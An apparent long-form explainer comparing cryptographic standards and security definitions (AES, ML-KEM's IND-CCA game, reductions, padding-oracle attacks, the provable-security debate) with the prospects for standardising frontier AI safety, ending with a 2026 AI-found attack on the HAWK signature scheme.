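# Why cryptographic security can be standardised and frontier AI safety may not be

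## What a technical standard needs before it can certify safety

Governments publish technical standards for encryption, and banks, browsers and armed forces build on them. Some people want similar standards for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. But a frontier model has little in common with a cipher. A cipher has one function, which is to make a message unreadable using a secret key and readable again for anyone who holds that key. A frontier model accepts any text, and once a developer connects it to other software, it may act in any setting, including ones nobody considered during testing.

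Cryptographers call a cipher a primitive, meaning a basic algorithm from which engineers build larger systems. A primitive has an interface, which is a fixed list of operations and the exact form of their inputs and outputs. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that the US government adopted in 2001, has two operations. One takes a key and a block of 128 bits and returns another block of 128 bits, and the other reverses it. A claim that AES is secure also needs a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. For example, the attacker might be able to obtain the encryption of any message but never see the key, and have no more computing power than a large state. A frontier model has an interface too, often just text in and text out, but an evaluator can learn almost nothing from it about what people will do with the model.

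### Outcome standards and process standards

An outcome standard states a property that the product must have. Under EN 1627, the European standard for burglar-resistant doors and windows, a door in class RC2 must hold out for three minutes against basic tools such as screwdrivers, wedges and pliers, according to a manufacturer's summary, Thermosash's *Resistance Classes According to DIN EN 1627-1630* (2022). A process standard states what the developer must do or document, without requiring a particular result. For doors, it might require the manufacturer to study burglary reports every year and keep records of design changes. A manufacturer could comply with every clause and still sell a door that gives way in ten seconds. Either kind of standard can have a conformance test, the procedure that decides whether a product meets it, such as a tester attacking the door for an outcome standard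 or an auditor reading the manufacturer's files for a process standard.

Standards also differ in who writes them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the federal government's cryptographic standards and has chosen several of the algorithms through open international competitions. In AI, it tests models and publishes voluntary guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework. Other standards come from bodies outside government, where manufacturers usually help to write the tests. EN 1627 comes from CEN, an association of Europe's national standards bodies. CEN's British member, BSI, had to publish the 2021 edition even though the British committee responsible for it had voted against it. A government can order its own agencies to use its standards, but an association relies on buyers, insurers or later laws to require the use of its standards.

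### How cryptography got its definitions

For most of its history, cryptography developed by trial and error. Someone proposed a cipher, others attacked it, and users trusted it until an attack worked. In *Proofs Probable*, a Communications of the ACM article on the 2012 Turing Award, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare calls it amazing that in 2,000 years people had never seriously asked what it means to break a cryptographic system.

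Before a standard can certify that a system is secure, it needs a definition of what counts as breaking it. In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman described a way to play poker over a communication line without a trusted third party. Each card was represented by a number x, and a player encrypted it by computing x^a mod q, the remainder when x^a is divided by a large prime q. The key was a, a secret odd number. Recovering x without the key looked infeasible. But raising a number to an odd power doesn't change whether it is a square modulo q, so the encrypted card revealed one bit of information about the real one. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, recalls sending Rivest an attack that used this bit to let the dealer control who got the aces. Rivest replied by return mail with a fix that stopped the dealer, but the other player could still read a few bits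 of the dealer's hand, enough to win at poker in the long run. Nobody had decrypted a whole card, and there was no definition of security to settle whether the scheme was broken.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security for encryption in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Public-key encryption at the time relied on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali objected that such a function might be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences. It might also hide the message as a whole while revealing part of it, such as the suit of a card. Their definition requires that anything an attacker can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form is something the attacker could also have worked out without it. For example, if the most likely suit has probability p, someone who hasn't seen the encrypted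 card can guess that suit and be right with probability p. An attacker who has the encrypted card must do no better, apart from a negligible margin.

No fixed public function can meet this requirement, because the same message always gives the same output and an attacker can encrypt a guess and compare. Goldwasser and Micali therefore used coin tosses to encrypt each bit, so that 0 and 1 each have many possible encodings. They then proved that any efficient attack on the scheme would yield an efficient way to tell squares from non-squares modulo a number whose prime factors are secret. They assumed that nobody can do this efficiently. Such an unproved belief that a mathematical problem takes infeasibly long to solve is called a hardness assumption.

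Textbooks usually state the requirement as a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, picked at random, and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is how much more often it guesses correctly than a coin toss would. Cryptographers call a mathematical statement of this kind a security definition, and NIST's recent encryption standard, ML-KEM, still uses a variant of this game to state its security claim.

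Proofs built on such definitions can fail. Lipton notes that the theorem may contain a mistake, the definition may omit a real attack (such as timing how long a device takes to compute), the problem assumed to be hard may turn out to be easy, and programmers may implement the protocol wrongly. Experts can also disagree about why a scheme failed. Lipton attributed the failure of one 2007 scheme to attacks that its designers had excluded, but one of the designers replied in a comment on his post that the proof had contained a bug.

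### What a definition does before any proof

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, credits definitions with changing the field more than algorithms or proofs did, and considers them useful even where nobody has proved anything. One rule in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) is to define what an object is before defining how good it is. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that ought to look random. A function that turns every 100-bit string into 200 zeros counts as a pseudorandom generator because it has the right inputs and outputs, but it is a terrible one. Quality is measured separately, by how well a test program can tell the generator's output from truly random bits. The program's advantage is the probability that it answers "generator" when given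 the generator's output, minus the probability that it gives the same answer when given random bits. A program that just looks for 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2^−200, which is almost 1.

The next step is to separate what the attacker may do from what counts as winning. For a block cipher such as AES, the attacker may ask for the encryption of any block, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, and wins by telling the cipher apart from a random shuffling of all possible blocks. Few real attackers have so much freedom. Rogaway defends allowing it because AES seems to meet the definition anyway, and because simple, pessimistic definitions of primitives are easier to build on than realistic ones.

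Authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and also exposes tampering, provides the best evidence that a definition helps even before there is a proof. Practitioners had wanted this for decades and assumed that adding a good authentication tag to a good cipher would achieve it. Some ways of combining the two do not work, but until about 2000 there was no definition to check them against. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency (NSA) released a scheme called dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and three other researchers broke it just as quickly. He explains that anyone who understood the new definition could see the flaw, while others would miss it. Rogaway helped write such definitions, so his explanation should be discounted somewhat, but the NSA had skilled cryptographers, and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

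First definitions also tend to contain errors. In 1995, Rogaway and Bellare published a definition of security for protocols that give two parties a shared key. Charles Rackoff then showed by example that it was too weak for some applications that would use the key. Because the definition was precise, Rogaway and Bellare could trace the problem to a single clause about when the attacker had to stop asking questions, and they removed it.

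### Why designers publish their ciphers

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The one now named after him, as *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains, is that security must depend only on the choice of key, so that the enemy can steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". A user can quickly replace a stolen key, but a stolen design compromises everyone who relied on its secrecy. The principle requires designers only to assume that the enemy knows the method, and Petitcolas points out that they don't have to publish it.

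The case for publishing came from experience with AES's predecessor, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977. DES was an IBM design that the NSA had helped to modify, and the design criteria for some of its components stayed secret, so people wondered whether it contained a trap door. *The AES Project* (Berson, 2020) attributes the slow uptake of DES to those suspicions and an immature market. For AES, NIST ran an open competition. Fifteen candidates entered the first round, and the NSA, which was advising NIST, stayed out to avoid a conflict of interest. At the first conference, in 1998, an audience member broke the candidate MAGENTA during its presentation. Two more years of cryptanalysis (breaking schemes or reducing the known effort needed to break them) followed before NIST chose a design by two young Belgians.

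Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a good design may well slow an attacker down, but they object to relying on it. They want AI developers to invite scrutiny, as the security community does. They also identify places where the comparison with security fails. Engineers can usually separate a security system's design from the private data inside it, but training data shapes what a model does, so fully disclosing the model may expose other people's data. And if a developer reveals the metrics that a model optimises, people may game them and make the model less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this second problem in security.

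### The six conditions

Cryptographic standards work as well as they do because the claims behind them nearly meet six conditions. Doors and ciphers illustrate these conditions equally well.

1. A bounded object: the claim covers a thing with known edges. EN 1627 rates the complete door set, frame included, rather than the lock alone, according to the standards catalogue iTeh.
2. A checkable violation: people other than the attacker can confirm a break. Someone who claims to have found a cipher's key can prove it by decrypting a fresh message.
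3. A stated threat model: the claim names the attacker's knowledge, access and means. EN 1627 has six classes, and BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance* describes the burglars behind them, starting with an opportunist who has small tools, little time and a dislike of noise.
4. A measure of strength: the claim puts a figure on the cost of an attack. Cryptographers count in bits of security, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations; the 56-bit keys of DES fell in 1998 to a machine that cost under $250,000 and needed 56 hours.
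5. Test results that carry over to use: what held in the laboratory holds in the field. The European test for manual break-ins does not assess how well the door is fixed to the building, as the Slovenian edition notes, SIST's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021).
6. A definition that captures the harm: whoever suffers the harm would recognise it in the definition. A burglar who breaks the glass beside a door and unlocks it from the inside, one of the attacks in lecture slides by Bellovin (2008), has not defeated the lock at all.

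A claim is refutable when it has a bounded object, a checkable violation, a stated threat model and a measure of strength. Without them, the vendor of a broken product can always reply that the fault lay in another component, that nothing bad really happened, that no real attacker has that kind of access, or that nobody promised it would last so long. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) uses this idea to rank hardness assumptions, which typically state that no attacker with running time t can solve a random problem of size n with probability above ε. It ranks an assumption higher if someone can publish a small challenge that becomes solvable if the assumption is false, and whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring ranks well because anyone can check a solution by multiplying two primes. One assumption that ranks poorly holds that any program able to output a certain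 pair of numbers must in some sense know the secret exponent that links them. It is unclear how anyone could show that a program doesn't know it.

A claim can also survive every attempt at refutation and still be worthless. In the summer of 1976 Lipton heard Gerry Popek present a large project to prove that an operating system's kernel, its innermost program, leaked no data. Popek had written the property as a formula and expected the proof to take two more years. Lipton walked to the blackboard and proved it on the spot, because the formula was true of every function and so had nothing to do with leaks. Popek said that they would have to find another formula.

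The British objections to the 2021 door standards are probably more typical. The committee believed that the standards missed attacks on locks, which British burglars are known to use, so a certified door might not stop an ordinary break-in. It also found that the tests were not repeatable or reproducible enough. If two laboratories can disagree about the same door, neither result is much evidence of how a door in somebody's house will perform. Product updates cause similar trouble. When safes are rated, a new version does not inherit the old version's listing, according to a text in the security archive Packet Storm.

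### Whether AI safety is waiting for its definitions

On one view, AI safety is where encryption was before 1982. Skilled people propose defences, other skilled people break them, and neither side can say exactly what a defence was supposed to achieve. The remedy would be to define that goal precisely, as Goldwasser and Micali did for encryption. Rogaway guessed in 2004 that definitions could do for other parts of computer science what they had done for cryptography, though he admitted he had no particular evidence. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) adds that people invent definitions rather than discover them. If so, the lack of a good definition of safe behaviour today is only weak evidence that there can be none, since message secrecy went without one for two millennia before it was defined.

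The opposing view is that open-ended behaviour rules such definitions out. A security game needs a rule that decides when the attacker has won. For a frontier model, that rule would have to identify harm in any text or action, although the same answer can be harmful in one context and useful in another. Hall and colleagues observe that in many of the interesting settings the goals are incomplete, dependent on context and partly social, so they cannot be given a full technical specification. They say the same of much of computer security, where no general certificate of "secure enough" exists either. Security engineers instead write narrow threat models and state plainly what these leave out, and Hall and colleagues recommend that AI researchers do the same.

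The history of cryptography gives less support than optimists might want to the idea that AI safety can be standardised. Goldwasser and Micali defined the secrecy of a message rather than security in general, and other definitions followed task by task, with repairs along the way. They had found a clearly bounded part of the problem for which they could write down a rule for judging whether an attack had succeeded, and it happened to be a part that people cared about a great deal. Whether "gives no real help to someone building a weapon" or "does not deceive the people overseeing it" can be defined in the same way depends on AI models, and cannot be settled from the history of cryptography.

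## How the encryption standard ML-KEM states its security claim

Before two computers can encrypt messages with a cipher such as AES, they need to share a secret key. Much of the internet's software sets up this key with methods that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or undoing exponentiation, and a large quantum computer could do both. In December 2016 NIST invited replacements in *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2016), and cryptographers submitted 82 candidates. After three rounds of public analysis, NIST selected one called Kyber for setting up keys. In August 2024 it published a variant, named ML-KEM, as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 203, *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024).

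### Three operations

A key-encapsulation mechanism lets two parties, Alice and Bob, set up a shared secret key over a line that anyone can read. Alice generates a pair of keys, publishes the encapsulation key and keeps the decapsulation key. Bob uses the published key to produce a 32-byte shared key and a ciphertext. He keeps the shared key and sends the ciphertext to Alice, who uses her decapsulation key to recover the same 32 bytes from it. ML-KEM comes in three sizes, and NIST recommends the middle one, ML-KEM-768, as the default.

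| Operation in ML-KEM-768 | Input | Fresh random bytes | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key generation | none | 64 | encapsulation key (1,184 bytes) and decapsulation key (2,400 bytes) |
| Encapsulation | encapsulation key (1,184 bytes) | 32 | shared key (32 bytes) and ciphertext (1,088 bytes) |
| Decapsulation | decapsulation key (2,400 bytes) and ciphertext (1,088 bytes) | none | shared key (32 bytes) |

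ML-KEM is clearly bounded. In ML-KEM-768, for example, a ciphertext must be 1,088 bytes long, so one of 1,089 bytes fails the input check. The standard specifies the correct output for every input that passes. It also gives the probability that the two parties end up with different keys without any interference, which is 2^−164.8 for this parameter set.

ML-KEM's security is based on a problem about linear equations with small errors. Given enough exact equations, anyone can find the unknowns with school algebra, but small random errors make the usual methods useless. Alice picks a secret s and small errors e, and publishes a random table A together with t = As + e. All arithmetic is modulo 3329, and each entry is a polynomial with 256 coefficients rather than a single number. Bob mixes her equations using small random values y, adds his own errors e₁ and e₂, and sends u = Aᵀy + e₁ and v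 = tᵀy + e₂ + μ. The term μ encodes his message, which is 256 random bits. Each coefficient of μ is 0 if its bit is 0 and about half of 3329 if its bit is 1.

Alice computes v − sᵀu. The large terms cancel and leave μ plus a little noise, so she reads a coefficient of 1,700 as 1 and a coefficient of 30 as 0. Someone who doesn't know s cannot make the large terms cancel.

Bob hashes his 256 bits together with a hash of Alice's public key, and takes both the shared key and all the randomness for his encryption from the result. Once Alice has recovered the bits, she can therefore repeat Bob's encryption and compare her result with the ciphertext she received. If they differ, decapsulation still returns 32 bytes, but these are a hash of the ciphertext and a secret random value, and are useless to the sender. Cryptographers call this implicit rejection.

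### The chosen-ciphertext game

NIST's 2016 call, whose criteria are in NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, named the security definition that general-purpose candidates should meet. Its usual abbreviation is IND-CCA, for indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack. It is a relative of the two-message game for encryption, except that the attacker has to recognise a key rather than a message. In guidance from September 2025, NIST describes it as an experiment between a challenger and an attacker:

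1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and runs encapsulation, which produces a ciphertext c and the real shared key.
2. The challenger also draws a random string of the same length as the real key.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to choose between the real key and the random string, and gives the attacker the chosen one along with c and the encapsulation key.
4. The attacker may submit any ciphertext except c and see what decapsulation returns, as often as its budget allows.
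5. The attacker guesses "real" or "random" and wins if the guess is right.

The attacker's advantage is the distance between its probability of winning and one half, so it can be at most 1/2. NIST gives the example of a mechanism named DONOTUSE, in which Bob sends the shared key as the ciphertext. The mechanism works, in that Alice and Bob always agree on the key, but the attacker can get an advantage of almost 1/2 just by checking whether the string it received equals the ciphertext c.

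Much smaller leaks also count. Suppose an attack reveals only the last bit of the real key, leaving the other 255 bits unknown. The attacker says "real" whenever the string ends in that bit and "random" otherwise. It is always right when the string is real and right half the time when the string is random, so it wins with probability 3/4, an advantage of 1/4.

Step 4 contains most of the threat model. Attackers can sometimes get an honest user to process ciphertexts that the attacker chose, so in the definition the attacker receives the results. When estimating security strength, NIST assumed that an attacker could submit at most 2^64 ciphertexts, but it reserved the right to consider attacks that use more. Submitting 2^64 ciphertexts at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

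Alice's re-encryption check exists because of this step. If ML-KEM lacked the check and used Bob's 256 bits as the shared key, an attacker could change c so slightly that the change disappears into the noise, then submit the result. The rules would allow this because the ciphertext is different, but it would decrypt to the same bits and the attacker would win. With the check, the altered ciphertext doesn't match Alice's re-encryption, so the attacker gets a useless hash. The encryption scheme inside ML-KEM lacks this protection, and NIST forbids using it alone.

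An attack refutes the claim for ML-KEM-768 if it wins the game noticeably more often than guessing would, using fewer computing resources than the standard says an attack must need. In principle, a referee could check this by playing many rounds against the attack. A blind guesser would win about 500 of 1,000 rounds, and the chance of winning 600 or more is less than one in a billion. But an attack could refute the claim and still need far more computation than anyone could carry out. The referee would then have to rely on mathematical analysis and on experiments with smaller versions of the scheme. This makes a violation harder to check than a stolen key, which someone can demonstrate by decrypting a message.

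### Five categories of strength

NIST defined five categories of security strength, each based on the computation needed to break a cipher, or find a collision in a hash function, that cryptographers already understood well. A hash function condenses any input into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and a collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. NIST chose these categories over bits of security because it expected estimates in bits to be very uncertain. Someone might discover new quantum algorithms, and nobody could predict how fast or expensive quantum computers would be.

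| Category | An attack must cost at least about as much as | NIST's estimate in classical gates | ML-KEM version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | searching for a 128-bit AES key | 2^143 | ML-KEM-512 |
| 2 | finding a collision in a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256 | 2^146 | none |
| 3 | searching for a 192-bit AES key | 2^207 | ML-KEM-768 |
| 4 | finding a collision in a 384-bit hash such as SHA3-384 | 2^210 | none |
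| 5 | searching for a 256-bit AES key | 2^272 | ML-KEM-1024 |

A gate is one elementary logical operation. A 128-bit AES key has 2^128 possible values, so NIST's figure of 2^143 gates implies that trying each key takes about 2^15 gates, or roughly 33,000.

The quantum figures depend on how long the attacker can keep a computation running. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, but must perform them one after another. NIST therefore estimates the number of gates needed to attack a 192-bit AES key as 2^233 divided by the length of the longest feasible chain of steps. A chain of 2^40 steps, about a year on the quantum machines that engineers envisaged in 2016, gives 2^193 gates. A chain of 2^96, which NIST associates with a thousand years on extraordinarily fast hardware, gives 2^137.

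The categories are a good but not fully objective measure of strength. An attack must meet the threshold on every metric that NIST considers potentially relevant to practical security, and the 2024 standard refers to "any realistic model of computation". NIST acknowledges that some models are more realistic than others. For example, two experts might agree on every step of an attack that needs few operations but an enormous amount of memory, and still disagree about whether it is easier to carry out than searching for an AES key.

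### What a reduction proves

Nobody has proved outright that ML-KEM is secure. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) explains that computer scientists lack the tools to prove that the problems behind practical encryption have no fast solution. Cryptographers instead prove conditional statements, called reductions, like Goldwasser and Micali's. The reduction for ML-KEM turns any successful attack into a way of solving Module Learning with Errors (Module-LWE), the noisy equations described above. The proof uses a version of the problem in which the solver only has to tell whether a list of numbers came from noisy equations or is random.

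The argument assumes that a program wins the game more than half the time. Someone trying to solve Module-LWE gives the program the list as Alice's public key and plays the challenger. If the list came from noisy equations, this is the ordinary game and the program keeps its advantage. If the list is random, Bob's u and v are noisy equations in his own secret y. Replacing u and v with random numbers too leaves a ciphertext that contains no information about his message, so no program can do better than guessing. The program's success rate must therefore drop either when the public key is replaced with random numbers or when u and v are, and measuring that drop distinguishes noisy equations from random numbers.

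A challenger who got the public key from elsewhere has no decapsulation key, so this sketch doesn't explain how the challenger answers the queries in step 4. The proof solves this by treating the hash functions as perfectly random functions that everyone must query where the challenger can see. To make a valid ciphertext, the attacker must first hash the underlying 256 bits, so the challenger sees those bits and can work out the answer. This idealisation is called the random oracle model, whereas real hash functions are fixed public programs. Judson and Feigenbaum note that cryptographers use the model widely even though some contrived schemes are secure in it and insecure in reality.

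If the program that solves Module-LWE takes 2^40 times as long as the attack it uses, the reduction can be correct even though an attack might be 2^40 times faster than solving Module-LWE. Cryptographers call a reduction tight when this difference in running time is small. Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026), in *CRYPTREC*, an evaluation for the Japanese programme of that name, found the reduction for ML-KEM tight against attackers who compute the hash functions on ordinary computers, and looser against those who can use a quantum computer. They also concluded that the known attacks require enough computation to satisfy NIST's categories.

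The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein is more critical on his cr.yp.to blog (2026). He points out that Kyber's documentation opens by basing the scheme's security on Module-LWE, states on page 19 that a reduction is non-tight, and never gives the size of the gap. The statement on page 19 probably concerns the quantum version of the proof, which would make it consistent with the Japanese evaluation. Even so, his complaint about the missing number is reasonable, because the security claim is supposed to be quantitative.

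The hardness of Module-LWE remains an assumption, and the evidence for it is that capable people have tried and failed to solve the problem. Kyber's designers estimated how much computation attacks would need as if the extra structure in "Module" did not help attackers, a judgement that an attack on module lattices tested in 2026. That year Daniel Simon also claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, the family that includes Module-LWE, and his claim was precise enough for three outsiders to settle it. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, so correcting Simon's analysis could not make it work.

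### Testing an implementation with known answers

A company that sells an ML-KEM product also has to show that its code computes the right function. Key generation and encapsulation use fresh randomness, so two correct products will give different outputs. NIST therefore specifies internal versions of these operations that take the random bytes as an input. A tester can then supply 64 fixed bytes to key generation and compare all 3,584 bytes of output with the known answer, and the product fails if a single bit is wrong. Manufacturers may use any sequence of steps that produces the right answer, so one can optimise for speed and another for resistance to eavesdropping on the hardware.

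Results from this conformance test are an unusually good guide to how the module will behave in use, because it will run the same function on the same kinds of input, mostly random bytes, and its correct output doesn't depend on who uses it or why. If a bug affected 1% of random inputs, the chance of passing 1,000 random tests would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Testing would almost certainly miss a bug that affects only a trillionth of inputs, but an attacker, who can choose ciphertexts, might look for it. The same goes for a trapdoor that a dishonest manufacturer builds in, triggered by one particular ciphertext. NIST acknowledges that its validation covers only a small number of inputs and cannot guarantee correct behaviour on all inputs.

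### What conformance leaves open

NIST acknowledges in the standard that conformance does not ensure that a particular implementation is secure, and that using a conforming product does not guarantee the security of the system it is part of.

One example is the randomness used in key generation. An attacker who can predict those 64 bytes can run key generation themselves and obtain Alice's decapsulation key without solving the lattice problem. The known-answer tests can't detect predictable bytes, because the tester supplies the bytes. NIST therefore requires an approved random generator, with a strength of at least 192 bits for ML-KEM-768. Approval has failed before. Judson and Feigenbaum cite Dual_EC_DRBG, an approved generator that many experts believe contained an NSA backdoor.

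A system that uses ML-KEM can also be insecure even if ML-KEM itself is secure. The game assumes that Bob has Alice's real encapsulation key. On a network, an impostor could send Bob their own key and claim to be Alice, and ML-KEM would then set up a secret key between Bob and the impostor. The surrounding protocol has to prevent this. NIST also warns that a mechanism combining ML-KEM with another method of agreeing on keys may not meet IND-CCA, even though ML-KEM does.

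Side channels leak information through a device's physical behaviour, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it draws. NIST recommends countermeasures but considers universal guidelines unlikely to help, since exposure varies so much between applications. For example, a stolen smart card is far more exposed than a server in a locked building. One common defence, masking, splits each secret value into random pieces so that power consumption reveals less. *Improving Correlation Power Analysis on Masked CRYSTALS-Kyber with Lattice Attack* (Kuo and Takayasu, 2026) describes an earlier attack that recovered a complete secret key from a masked version of Kyber using 7,000 recordings of power consumption. Such an attack exposes the device's key but doesn't refute the claim in FIPS 203, because attackers in the IND-CCA game can't measure power.

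### Padding oracles

The best-known case of a security definition that left out something real attackers can do dates from 2002. CBC mode, a common way of encrypting long messages, splits them into blocks, which are 8 bytes long in this example. To decrypt a block, the receiver runs the cipher backwards and then combines the result bit by bit with the previous ciphertext block, using XOR. Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender pads them with one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver checks the padding after decrypting and often returns an error if it is wrong.

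Serge Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that this error message is enough for an attacker to read the text without learning the key. The attacker puts a block of their own in front of an intercepted block and sends both to the receiver. They vary the last byte of their own block until the receiver accepts the padding. The decrypted text then almost certainly ends in 1, and since the attacker knows their own byte, they can work out the last byte of the cipher's output. Next they adjust that byte so that the text ends in 2 and vary the one before it until the padding is valid again, and so on through the block. Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, so an eight-byte block takes about 1,024. XORing the recovered bytes with the original preceding block gives the plaintext.

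Vaudenay applied the same idea to HCBC, an encryption mode, and recovered part of the secret key. HCBC's designers had proved it secure against attackers who can choose the messages to be encrypted. The proof was correct, but its definition of security didn't cover attackers who can also learn whether a ciphertext decrypted to something valid, which real receivers revealed.

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) trace how the problem persisted in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining encryption and authentication was secure in CBC mode, but his model omitted the padding. Vaudenay and three colleagues published a padding attack on TLS in 2003. A 2006 revision removed most of the timing difference between the two kinds of error, and its designers judged the rest too small to exploit. In 2011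 other researchers proved the revised scheme secure, assuming that receivers never reveal why they reject a message. Two years later Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited the remaining timing difference. The 2018 version of TLS dropped CBC mode.

IND-CCA is partly an answer to attacks that exploit hints about padding. The definition already lets the attacker see complete decapsulation results, so such a hint would add nothing. ML-KEM's implicit rejection serves the same purpose. A bad ciphertext produces 32 ordinary-looking bytes instead of an error, and NIST requires the module to destroy its internal record of whether the ciphertext check failed. But if a device takes slightly longer when the check fails, an attacker can learn the result from the timing, which the IND-CCA definition does not cover.

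### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, have argued since 2004 that their field overstates what its proofs show. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. The Journal of Cryptology published it as a position paper. The journal's *Editor's Note* (2007) reported that the paper was controversial and that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal.

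They object partly to the word "proof", which suggests complete certainty and discourages outsiders from asking questions, and would prefer "argument". But most of their case consists of examples, such as Bluetooth pairing. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he described as a rigorous proof of security for a pairing method in which the owner checks that two devices display the same six digits. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the method. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, which has two coordinates, but the digits depend only on the first. An attacker in the middle could set the second to zero without changing the digits, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero. Lindell had treated each point as a single indivisible object, so in his model the attacker's change would have made the two devices display different digits.

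Koblitz and Menezes also criticise the security claims made for lattice cryptography, the family to which ML-KEM belongs. Its supporters often cite a theorem by Oded Regev, which shows that, up to some factor, solving typical noisy equations is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of a certain lattice problem. The cryptographer Chris Peikert described such results as a "hard-and-fast guarantee". Koblitz, Menezes and colleagues calculated the factor for one reasonable choice of parameters and got 2^504. If the lattice problem took 2^300 operations, the theorem would guarantee only that solving the equations takes at least 2^−204 operations, which is less than one.

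Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calling the claims "utterly wrong" and accusing Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding 25 years of theoretical research. When Koblitz repeated the criticism in a magazine for mathematicians, Luca Trevisan answered on his blog with *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) and linked to letters of protest from Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Krawczyk. Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs because they fall short of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes now quote that phrase with approval. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole classes of attack, and that a failed attempt at a proof sometimes exposes a weakness.

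By 2019, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. The critics are right that a proof alone rarely justifies a particular key size. In August 2019, for example, Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge signatures in MQDSS, another candidate in NIST's competition, with 2^95 operations, although its designers had a security proof and claimed 128 bits of security. The proof held only for larger parameters than the designers had chosen. The defenders' best point is that in cases like TLS and Bluetooth, people could identify exactly which assumption had failed because someone had written it down.

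NIST's position had been close to the critics' from the start. In its 2016 call, NIST did not require a proof of security but promised to consider any that submitters provided. ML-KEM has one, but its place in category 3 is based on estimates of the computing resources the best known attacks would need. NIST will review the standard every five years, or sooner if someone finds a mathematical weakness.

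## How cryptographic claims were refuted in 2026, from HAWK to lattice encryption

In 2026 AI models started to find mathematical weaknesses of that kind. The clearest case is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the real website. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 NIST asked cryptographers for additional schemes that would resist quantum attacks.

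On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round, according to its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

### The symmetry in HAWK's lattice

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK starts with a square grid and hides it by rotating it through an unknown angle. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind post-quantum cryptography, describes the general idea as hiding a convenient lattice behind a random transformation. HAWK's public key describes the rotated grid, and the secret key lets its holder reverse the rotation. Anyone else who can reverse it can sign messages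 in the holder's name. HAWK's designers assumed that reversing it without the secret key would take infeasibly long.

NIST had doubts about that assumption, and *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides from August, includes its request for further analysis. The slides also trace how HAWK's proofs became more rigorous between 2022 and 2025 while the hard problem they relied on became more specialised.

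The idea behind the attack was already public. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, had proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could recover the key by solving a problem of about half the size. As a rough analogy, someone who knows where the paper was folded to make an inkblot only has to reconstruct half of the blot. But van Gent and Pulles had no way to find such a symmetry in HAWK's disguised grid, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

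Mythos found one. HAWK builds its grid from polynomials. Replacing x with −x flips the sign of every odd power and maps the undisguised grid onto itself. The disguise hides this symmetry from an attacker, but Straznickas and Weis (2026) show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that it corresponds to a shortest vector (the shortest step between two grid points) in a second lattice that anyone can compute from the public key.

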